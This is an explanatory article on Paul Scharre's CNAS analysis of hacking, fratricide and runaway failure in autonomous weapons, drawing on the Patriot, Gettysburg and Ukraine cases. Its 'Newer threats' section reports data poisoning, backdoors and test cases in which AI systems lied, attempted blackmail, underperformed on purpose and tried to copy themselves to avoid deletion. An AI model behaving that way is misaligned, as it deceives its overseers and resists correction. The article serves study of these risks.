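# Paul Scharre and CNAS on hacking, fratricide and operational risk in autonomous weapons

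## What did Scharre and CNAS set out to examine?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no human has individually chosen. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for years, and much of the debate concerns the legal and moral questions of whether a machine should decide to kill and who is responsible when it kills the wrong person. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has pressed a separate concern about safety. Scharre argues that an autonomous weapon that fails, or that an enemy hacks, can keep attacking the wrong targets, perhaps many at once, before anyone can stop it. It may attack its own side, which soldiers call fratricide or friendly fire.

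Scharre served as a US Army Ranger and then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the team that drafted the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 of 2012. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He made the safety argument at length in the report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which CNAS published in February 2016. He returned to it in *Army of None* (2018), a book for general readers that also covers the history, engineering and ethics of these weapons.

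The report is part of a CNAS series on the ethics of autonomy, and the MacArthur Foundation supported the research. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views are Scharre's own. He wrote for the defence officials who decide whether to buy autonomous weapons and the commanders who would be accountable for them on the battlefield.

### Three types of human control

Scharre first classifies machines in general by what a person can do while they are working. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval from a human "in the loop". A computer works this way when it downloads an update but needs the user's approval to install it. The military example is the HARM, an American missile that follows radar signals to their source after the crew chooses which radar to target.

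In supervised autonomous operation, the machine keeps going unless a person steps in, and the human is "on the loop". Examples include a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the Phalanx, a warship gun that can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches and can halt it.

In fully autonomous operation, the person is "out of the loop" and cannot watch the machine and correct it in time. A household thermostat runs this way while its owner is away, and the owner finds out whether it worked on coming home. Scharre's military example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies over a wide area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. People decide where to send the Harpy and what kind of target it should attack, but nobody chooses the particular radar.

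The labels describe a relation between a person and a machine, so the same device can move from one label to another. A thermostat that its owner can check and change from a phone is supervised while the owner is looking. A person can also supervise a machine without having real control over it. Scharre's example is a passenger who may grab the wheel of an autonomous car at highway speed in dense traffic, which he calls "merely the illusion of control". Similarly, he says that approval in a semi-autonomous system counts only if the operator has enough information to make a real decision.

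Whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is. A land mine is very simple but goes off with no human in the loop, while a complex AI system that sifts hours of drone video and proposes targets is still semi-autonomous if an officer decides on each attack. Everyday language confuses complexity with autonomy, because people tend to call a simple device "automatic", a rule-following one "automated" and a learning one "autonomous". Scharre notes that two people can therefore disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous even when they agree on everything it does.

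### Effective control and risk

Because an autonomous system may operate with nobody watching it in real time, Scharre holds that effective control over it has two components. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave where it is used, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it does something unintended. He defines failure as any loss of effective control, so even a machine that follows its programming perfectly has failed if the result is something its operator did not want.

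The type of human control mostly affects how well people can correct a system's failures, while complexity mostly affects how well they can predict them. Scharre's evidence on complexity comes largely from aviation and software. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Other failures occur in conditions that nobody thought to test. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to crossing it.

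Training does not fully solve this. Scharre cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. The airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disengaged, but the plane was still flying normally, and the pilots correctly identified the fault within eleven seconds. They then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it into the Atlantic, partly because its automated processes were so opaque to them. Neural networks, which learn from data instead of following written rules, are even harder to predict. In one experiment Scharre cites, image-recognition networks identified patterns of static and wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Such networks did about as well as people on ordinary pictures, but they made mistakes no person would make, which operators can hardly plan for because they cannot imagine them.

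Scharre argues that most complex systems behave well under most conditions, but that their operators lack confidence about where the safe conditions end. He does not conclude that these systems are unpredictable.

Scharre defines risk as both the probability of a failure and its consequences. The consequences accumulate from the moment the system starts to misbehave until a human corrects it or it stops by itself, and they depend on the task as well as the machine. A car that malfunctions on a closed track is less dangerous than the same car among pedestrians. A weapon's damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before anyone corrects it, also depends on factors such as how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

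Scharre uses a Pentagon term from Directive 3000.09, "unintended engagement", for the outcome he fears. It means a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term covers fratricide, civilian deaths and an accidental shot that escalates a crisis.

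### The limits of the question

To narrow the inquiry, Scharre assumes that the weapon works, meaning it can carry out attacks consistent with the laws of war under most operating conditions. He concedes that this is contestable and defends it only for limited situations, such as undersea warfare or attacks on military vehicles where no civilians are present, with tight bounds on time and area. He also sets aside moral and legal responsibility and asks only what makes human control effective, whereas other writers had asked what makes it "meaningful".

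Scharre assumes that autonomous weapons generally work and examines what happens when they fail. This assumption is generous to the weapons, and it gives his argument much of its force. Better sensors could weaken the criticism that machines cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, but Scharre's argument already allows for them. The assumption also means that his conclusions have little bearing on objections to autonomous weapons on principle, or on doubts that they could ever operate lawfully in a city.

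He also measures the risk against that of an equivalent weapon with a human in the loop. People make terrible mistakes in war and commit deliberate atrocities, so the possibility that an autonomous weapon might kill the wrong people does not show that it is riskier. To isolate the effect of human control, Scharre compares weapons for destroying radars. He uses the HARM, the Harpy and two imaginary reusable drones, one semi-autonomous and one fully autonomous. The two drones share the same sensors and targeting software, so the autonomous one may misidentify radars no more often than the other, and Scharre's case rests on what happens after the first mistake.

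### Reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", although the Harpy was already an exception. Ten years later, there are reports of two attacks in Ukraine in which machines made the final choice of target, though the evidence is uneven.

The earlier attack became public on 10 June 2026, when the magazine New Scientist reported an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone maker. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the attack was a test carried out around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without any human involvement in the decision. Kokhanovskyy described a "Terminator mode" in which the drones would attack any target inside a set area.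 The Ukrainian site InternetUA relayed in *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) that piloted drones went to look afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers.

This evidence is thin. It comes from one man in the arms business who claims first-hand knowledge of the test, although his present company took no part in it, according to the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus in *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapons. The deaths are inferred from bodies that others found later, on an active front. It is also unclear how well the drones chose their targets compared with human pilots, which is the comparison Scharre's question calls for. If the account is true, the drones were set to attack whatever they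 found in the chosen area, so the safety of Ukrainian troops and civilians depended on keeping them out of it.

Physical evidence supports the later case. On 24 August 2026 the New York Times reported that a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system had exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the findings to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. They also had debris from several other attacks and believe it proves that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target, according to the Norwegian site Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The investigators are a party to the war, but outside specialists can check wreckage.

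It is harder to establish how much the drone decided. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the strongest label, but human operators had sent the drone to a specific site. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of a treaty, says the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the gas station and that it flew with no link to the operators. If they had particular tanks in mind, the drone was close to a semi-autonomous weapon that steers itself over the last stretch. If it had to find any suitable tank on arrival, it was an autonomous weapon with a very small search area.

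The deaths do not seem to have come from a wrong choice of target in either case. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks, scattering fragments. Its navigation failed, and nobody could correct it because the link was gone. Scharre's second condition was therefore not met, though only for one small drone. Neither incident resembles the mass failure he warns about.

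### The US directive in 2026

Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped to write, still sets the American rules for autonomous weapons. The first version, dated 21 November 2012, was meant to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Scharre's definition of risk follows that wording, with one part for probability and one for consequences.

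The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The directive permits such weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the Department of Defense, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it is exempt. This review is in addition to the testing that every weapon goes through. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision made the review easier to navigate and added no major new limits.

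On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for systems that are "controllable". Its definition of the term, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, is very nearly Scharre's second condition.

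A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would happen to the existing safeguards. Gallego pointed out that the 2023 text requires weapons to work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow their operators to shut them down and resist manipulation by an enemy. The senator also warned that a hasty rewrite "risks friendly fire and civilian harm incidents", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

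The 90 days ended at the beginning of September. News outlets do not appear to have reported a new directive since then, so the January 2023 version is the latest one known. But the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the policy, and it may have finished a revision without announcing it.

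## Why could one failure become mass fratricide?

Any weapon can hit the wrong target once. How much further the harm could spread depends on what Scharre calls the weapon's damage potential.

A weapon's damage potential depends first on its inherent hazard, which is determined by what it carries and what it attacks. A weapon armed with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. The damage also depends on the weapon's ammunition and range, how fast it attacks, and how long the failure lasts before someone corrects it. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both were fully autonomous.

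The damage from a fault depends on both how fast the weapon attacks and how long people take to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that an automatic gun attacks a new target every ten seconds and its crew needs a minute to notice a fault and switch it off. The gun could attack six wrong targets in that minute. An autonomous weapon can therefore have a high damage potential even while a person supervises it.

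Scharre also adds up the damage potential of all weapons of one type in use at once, because a software flaw in one is probably present in the rest.

### The same fault in four weapons

Scharre imagines that his four anti-radar weapons all have the same fault and mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM missile flies for only about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so the crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. A targeting fault can cause damage only if the wrong object is in the missile's view during that time. If one missile hits the wrong target, the crew can stop firing others.

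The Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours and search a wide area, so it is more likely to find something it misidentifies. Its operators also know less at launch. A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar is near civilians, while a Harpy's operators can only judge the area in general. But a Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so each one can hit at most one wrong target. The operators can stop launching Harpies, though they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

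The semi-autonomous drone would also search a wide area, but it would send each target to a human controller, perhaps with an image, and wait for approval. One missile might go astray before the controller noticed the problem and refused the next target, so Scharre estimates that the drone could do about as much damage as the HARM.

The fully autonomous drone could carry several missiles, fly for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles. In a runaway engagement, it would keep attacking the wrong targets without waiting for human approval until it ran out of ammunition. Even if a faulty drone never fired, troops would have to stay away from it. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands.

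The semi-autonomous drone's advantage depends on the controller recognising a wrong target. If the controller sees only what the faulty sensor reports, or approves whatever the software proposes, the drone could make the same mistake several times.

### Many copies of one program

People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake. Identical programs, however, will tend to repeat a mistake whenever the same conditions occur. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause makes many seemingly independent systems fail together. Scharre's example is the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where an earthquake cut off the power supply and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

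An illustrative calculation shows why shared faults matter. If each of 50 drones has a 1% chance of developing a targeting fault on a mission, the expected number of failures is 50 × 0.01, or 0.5, whether the faults are independent or shared.

If 50 drones each have a 1% chance of failing on a mission and their faults are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fail. The chance that five or more will fail is about 1 in 7,000, and the chance that all 50 will fail is practically zero (0.01^50). If the drones share a single fault, the average failure rate is still 1%, but all 50 fail together on 1% of missions and none fail on the rest.

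Real weapons would fall between these extremes, because drones in different places meet different conditions. Semi-autonomous weapons can also share a software fault, and so can the computers that advise human crews. But Scharre argues that a person who approves each attack can prevent further mistaken attacks after the first.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre's main wartime evidence comes from the Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

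A British Tornado jet was hit first, as it returned to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March (Scharre gives 24 March). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, like the HARM. Its criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent.

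The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have answered a coded signal from the Patriot, but it had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had a limited picture of the airspace.

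They had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence, killing both men on board the jet. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Scharre counts the computer's classification, the IFF and the human in the loop as three independent failures in this case. But the inquiry's findings suggest that they were linked, because a single fault on the jet weakened all three safeguards. The computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the operators trusted the computer.

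The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot shot down on 2 April. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how an attempt to prevent another accident contributed to this one. Commanders had left the Patriots in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired.

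Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The missile hit the F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre suggested that the missile's seeker may have found no ballistic missile and homed in on the jet instead, but Army investigators were still unsure why it hit the jet.

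Scharre writes that humans were in the loop in both cases. By his own definitions, this is true only of the Tornado shootdown, because an operator approved that shot. The Patriot that hit the F/A-18 was a supervised autonomous weapon, since it would fire unless someone stopped it.

### Rare errors over millions of encounters

The Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of their 11 engagements, or 18%. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a study by Pentagon advisers, reports that about 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistakes in that many encounters would be a very low rate, but the Army still found the result unacceptable.

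Scharre uses this to show how a weapon can pass its tests and still be dangerous. Officials might reasonably approve a weapon if tests showed that it made a fratricidal error only once in 10,000 encounters, but at that rate it would make about 200 errors in two million encounters. The Patriots did far better than this. The figure of 200 assumes that nobody withdraws the weapon after the first few errors.

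Testing a weapon to a safer standard would be very hard. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without an error. They would need about six million to show that it is no higher than 1 in two million, which would still mean about one error in the example above. Without such data, people have to rely on judgement. Scharre recalls that after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones.

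### Normal accidents

Scharre writes that the Army has since corrected the problems behind the two shootdowns. But Hawley wrote a year later that the Army had still not fully corrected many of the weaknesses in its crews' training and experience, and that similar incidents still occurred when it tested new Patriot software. Scharre doubts that engineers can find every such problem in advance, and cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly leads to another, people have little time to understand what is happening. Perrow concludes that accidents in such systems may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough time.

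Perrow's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the one stuck open.

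The Patriot shootdowns fit this pattern, as both Scharre and Hawley point out. But the theory gives no accident rate, so a commander can't use it to predict whether an accident will happen next month or in 50 years. It also doesn't explain by itself why many weapons would fail together. Scharre's argument needs the shared software fault to explain that.

### Operators who trusted the machine

Human control may not be much of a safeguard if the Patriots shot down friendly aircraft while people were in control of them. An internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call such trust automation bias. Hawley had warned the Army about the danger in 1992, but it went on to reduce its crews' training and experience. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that people are very bad at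 watching a machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment.

Scharre accepts that people in the loop will not prevent every failure, but he argues that they can stop one failure from becoming many. He thinks the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was too unusual to be repeated, but that a misidentification like the Tornado's could well have happened again. In training, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. A day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Scharre infers that human intervention kept the shootdowns from turning into mass fratricide, and that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more aircraft.

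This is plausible, but nobody can test it. Hawley's account gives it some support. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the Patriots from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that war. But the Air Force acted only after a second aircraft had been lost, and the earlier precaution of putting the launchers on standby had helped cause that loss. Commanders could also ground a fully autonomous weapon between missions, but they might be unable to stop the ones already in the air, and the Patriot cases provide little evidence about that.

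Better training may not be enough either. Ding (2024) traces military software accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, to design decisions made long before the battle, often with little input from the people who would use the system. According to Hawley, for example, the engagement logic in the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to defend against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. The Patriot had to work in crowded airspace, where misidentification was much more likely. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for human oversight of AI weapons are largely fixed once a system is in use.

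### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations and attribute their success to skilled people who constantly look for signs of failure and learn from near misses. The US Navy's submarine force is Scharre's main example. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003, the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

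*Army of None* describes the crews of Aegis, the Navy's automated air defence system for warships, in similar terms. They understand the system's behaviour in detail because they write and test the "doctrines" that determine what it will do automatically.

Scharre answers that few militaries could match these standards. SUBSAFE covers one small community within one navy, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thinks it is effectively impossible to hold every autonomous weapon in many countries to the same standard. Militaries have not always handled even nuclear weapons carefully enough. In 2007 an American bomber carried six of them between two bases without its crew knowing. Hawley adds that the Army's Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017.

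### The USS Gettysburg

An Aegis ship has since shot down a friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Both crew members ejected before the Gettysburg's missile hit their jet. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

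Automation played a documented part in the shootdown. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found the ship's IFF and data link had failed repeatedly, and that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group had done almost nothing about the IFF failures. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers, which makes it a real example of one software fault spreading through a fleet.

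But a person decided to fire, and the investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision was wrong given the information available. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises too little joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. The case supports Scharre's warning about shared faults, but it also shows that people can repeat an error. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the second jet survived only because the shot narrowly missed.

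There appears to be no recorded case of mass fratricide by autonomous weapons. Scharre describes it as a possibility and cites no examples. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that these weapons are safe, because militaries have so far made little use of weapons that could fail in this way.

### The CNA study

*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis 2018), written for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, is more reassuring. Lewis, who had briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot's performance, judged that the real risk from commonly voiced concerns about military AI was "low", measured by outcomes such as civilian casualties and fratricide. Some of these concerns did not match the technology of the time, and others did not account for the larger military process for using force, of which a weapon is only one part.

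The study examined four concerns: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them and that they cannot tell civilians from combatants. It did not examine the concern that many weapons could fail together, so Lewis's judgement does not directly contradict Scharre's argument. Lewis also warned that other factors in how militaries develop and use AI could create operational risks if left unaddressed.

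Scharre's report does not respond to the study, which came out two years later. The point about the larger process is still a fair challenge, because planning, airspace rules and communications can prevent a faulty weapon from doing harm. They did not save the Tornado, whose route home did not account for the Patriots' positions. The battery that shot it down had no direct link to its headquarters.

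## What could an enemy do, and how might a "flash war" start?

The Patriot shootdowns were accidents, but in war an enemy would also try to cause such failures deliberately. Scharre sees this as the crucial difference between weapons and other complex systems, such as nuclear plants and spacecraft, whose operators are all trying to keep them safe.

This makes test results less reassuring. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 encounters because of a rare combination of conditions. In trials, that combination comes up by chance, but an enemy who discovered it could recreate it at will, and the measured rate would no longer reflect the risk. The same trick would probably work on every weapon with the same software, so the enemy could choose when to cause a common-mode failure.

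### Three kinds of attack

Scharre distinguishes three ways to manipulate an autonomous weapon. One is hacking, in which the attacker breaks into the software. In 2015, two hackers revealed that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road, and demonstrated this on a Jeep with a Wired magazine reporter inside.

Spoofing means feeding a system false data so that it misreads its surroundings. An example would be an enemy deliberately causing a Patriot to register a false missile track like the one that led to the F/A-18 shootdown.

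In behavioural hacking, the attacker exploits a system's predictable responses. Scharre gives the example of a London trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with using high-speed trading algorithms to manipulate the stock market. In war, if a drone always returns fire, an enemy might provoke it into shooting at a moment of the enemy's choosing. Encryption and software updates would not prevent this, because the enemy has not broken into anything.

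Behavioural hacking also complicates Scharre's idea of effective control. Operators need to predict what their weapon will do, but a weapon the enemy can predict is easier to manipulate. Militaries therefore have good reason to keep their weapons' rules secret.

Scharre thinks people are harder to manipulate in this way. A soldier ordered over the radio to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a ruse, and an officer given the coordinates of their own base will assume a mistake. But false information can mislead people too, as it did the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A human in the loop helps most when that person has another source of information or enough time to doubt the first one.

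### Images that fool a neural network

An enemy may also be able to fool weapons that recognise targets by sight. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), the computer scientists Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune created the static and wavy lines that networks mistook for animals. They repeatedly altered images and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in a chosen label. A network learns which features separate one label from another in its training pictures, so a pattern can contain the features it associates with an animal and still look nothing like one to a person. An enemy can search systematically for such errors, which operators can hardly plan for.

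The experiment is now more than a decade old. The 99.6% figure that Scharre cites measures the networks' confidence about images made to fool them, not their error rate, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current targeting system would fail. Scharre has become fairly optimistic about AI's ability to recognise objects. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast, that AI could probably become better than people at telling whether someone in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. He considers it much harder to decide whether a person with a rifle is an enemy fighter, since civilians in some places carry rifles for protection.

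### Newer threats

Scharre added to his list of threats in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, March 2026). Enemies could poison the data an AI system learns from, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour they can trigger later. They could give the system malicious inputs, or leave false data in its surroundings "like cognitive land mines" without gaining access to it. The AI might also deceive its own users. In tests, AI systems have lied, tried to blackmail people, deliberately underperformed and tried to copy themselves secretly to avoid deletion. Scharre calls such scheming a new kind of insider threat.

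Poisoned data and backdoors can compromise a system before a military unit receives it, too early for battlefield security to prevent. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested data poisoning may be easier than people had believed. The evidence of deception comes from tests of general-purpose AI models, not weapons, so it matters more if militaries use such models to analyse intelligence or propose targets.

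AI also makes hacking easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a well-defended simulated network without human help in every completed run.

Scharre uses two cyber weapons to show that designers can limit the harm when a weapon spreads out of control. Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. By 2010 it had infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards kept it from damaging them. Russia's NotPetya, released in 2017, had no such safeguards. It spread beyond its Ukrainian targets and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide.

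The two weapons also had different purposes. Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage particular machines without being noticed, whereas NotPetya destroyed data on the computers it infected. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of safeguards, but it does show that a weapon can escape its operators' control and still do little harm if its designers restricted what it can attack.

### Would cutting the radio link help?

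Cutting a weapon's radio link could make it safer by closing off one way for hackers to reach it. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Scharre described a hacker who had built a drone that sought out other drones and took control of them through their communications. Those were commercial drones with unencrypted links, and military links are harder to break into.

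Scharre replies that cutting the communications link blocks only one route for an attack. Malware can also enter through connections that technicians make during maintenance, and USB drives are notorious for spreading it across military computers. Stuxnet reached networks that had no connection to the internet. Cutting the link might make an enemy less likely to take over the weapon, but the weapon's operators could no longer regain control or give it a new task. Scharre concludes that keeping the link will probably be less risky.

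Whether he is right depends on what operators could do after a takeover. Suppose a drone carries eight missiles. With a link, an enemy has a 2% chance of taking it over on a mission, but its operators regain control after one wrong attack. Without a link, the chance is 0.5%, but a hijacked drone fires all eight missiles at wrong targets. The expected number of wrong attacks per mission is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 with the link and 0.005 × 8 = 0.04 without it, so cutting the link doubles the expected harm.

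But a capable hacker might lock the operators out. The drone with the link would then also fire all eight missiles, and the expected number of wrong attacks would rise to 0.16 (0.02 × 8). Cutting the link would reduce the expected harm by three-quarters.

Scharre recognises this weakness in remote control. The crews of today's supervised autonomous weapons are usually on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon, where they have wired connections to it and can physically disable it. A distant supervisor depends on software, and one hack could both start the wrong attacks and prevent the supervisor from stopping them. His reply is therefore more convincing for weapons within reach of their crews than for distant drones, which are the weapons whose radio links people might want to cut.

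Jamming is a stronger reason to remove the human, because an enemy who drowns out the link with radio noise cuts off human control anyway. In the 2018 talk, Scharre called the link the fragile part of a drone and said the United States had acknowledged that Russia was jamming American drones in Syria. The owner has to decide in advance what the drone should do if it loses the link.

Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone can also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" drone can attack targets it finds on its own, such as a mobile missile launcher whose position nobody knew at take-off. Militaries may want that last ability, but it would let an enemy with a jammer decide when human control ends. Scharre suggests that people in nearby vehicles could often approve attacks over short-range links,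 which are harder to jam.

### From a flash crash to a flash war

Besides deliberate interference by an enemy, Scharre worries about what could happen when two sides' autonomous weapons simply meet. He uses a stock market crash as his model for this.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators first traced this "flash crash" to a computer program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, reacted and drove prices down further. Other researchers disputed this account. Five years later, prosecutors charged a London trader, whose conduct a senior regulator called "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Several causes probably combined, and Scharre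 claims only that automated trading made the crash worse.

A flash war would be a conflict that escalates in a similar way. Scharre argues that trading firms hide their algorithms from competitors, and militaries have even more reason to hide theirs. Each side can therefore test its weapons only against a guess about how the enemy's will behave.

When opposing autonomous weapons meet, they may interact in ways neither side intended, even if each works as designed. Scharre gives the example of an American underwater drone that the Chinese navy seized and later returned. If a Chinese robot had tried to seize the drone, and the Americans had programmed it to shoot at anything that grabbed it, the two machines might have started shooting at each other without any person deciding to fight.

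The first shot could also come from a drone on patrol. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to attack, because it cannot return, but a reusable drone can patrol a disputed area before any fighting starts. If that drone is armed and fully autonomous, its owner may in effect have let it decide whether to begin hostilities. It could correctly identify and destroy an enemy radar while its own government was trying to avoid war.

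If both sides' machines react faster than people can, each response may trigger another before a commander understands the first. Competition makes this more likely, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre quoted former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions, but faster. Each side could conclude that it has to remove people from the loop even if both would prefer to keep them there.

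After the 2010 crash, regulators added "circuit breakers" that halt trading when a price moves too quickly. A handful trip on an average day, and more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. In war, nobody has the authority to stop both sides. CNAS (2021) warned that people might lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war if they handed operations to machines to keep up with an enemy.

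### Limits of the comparison

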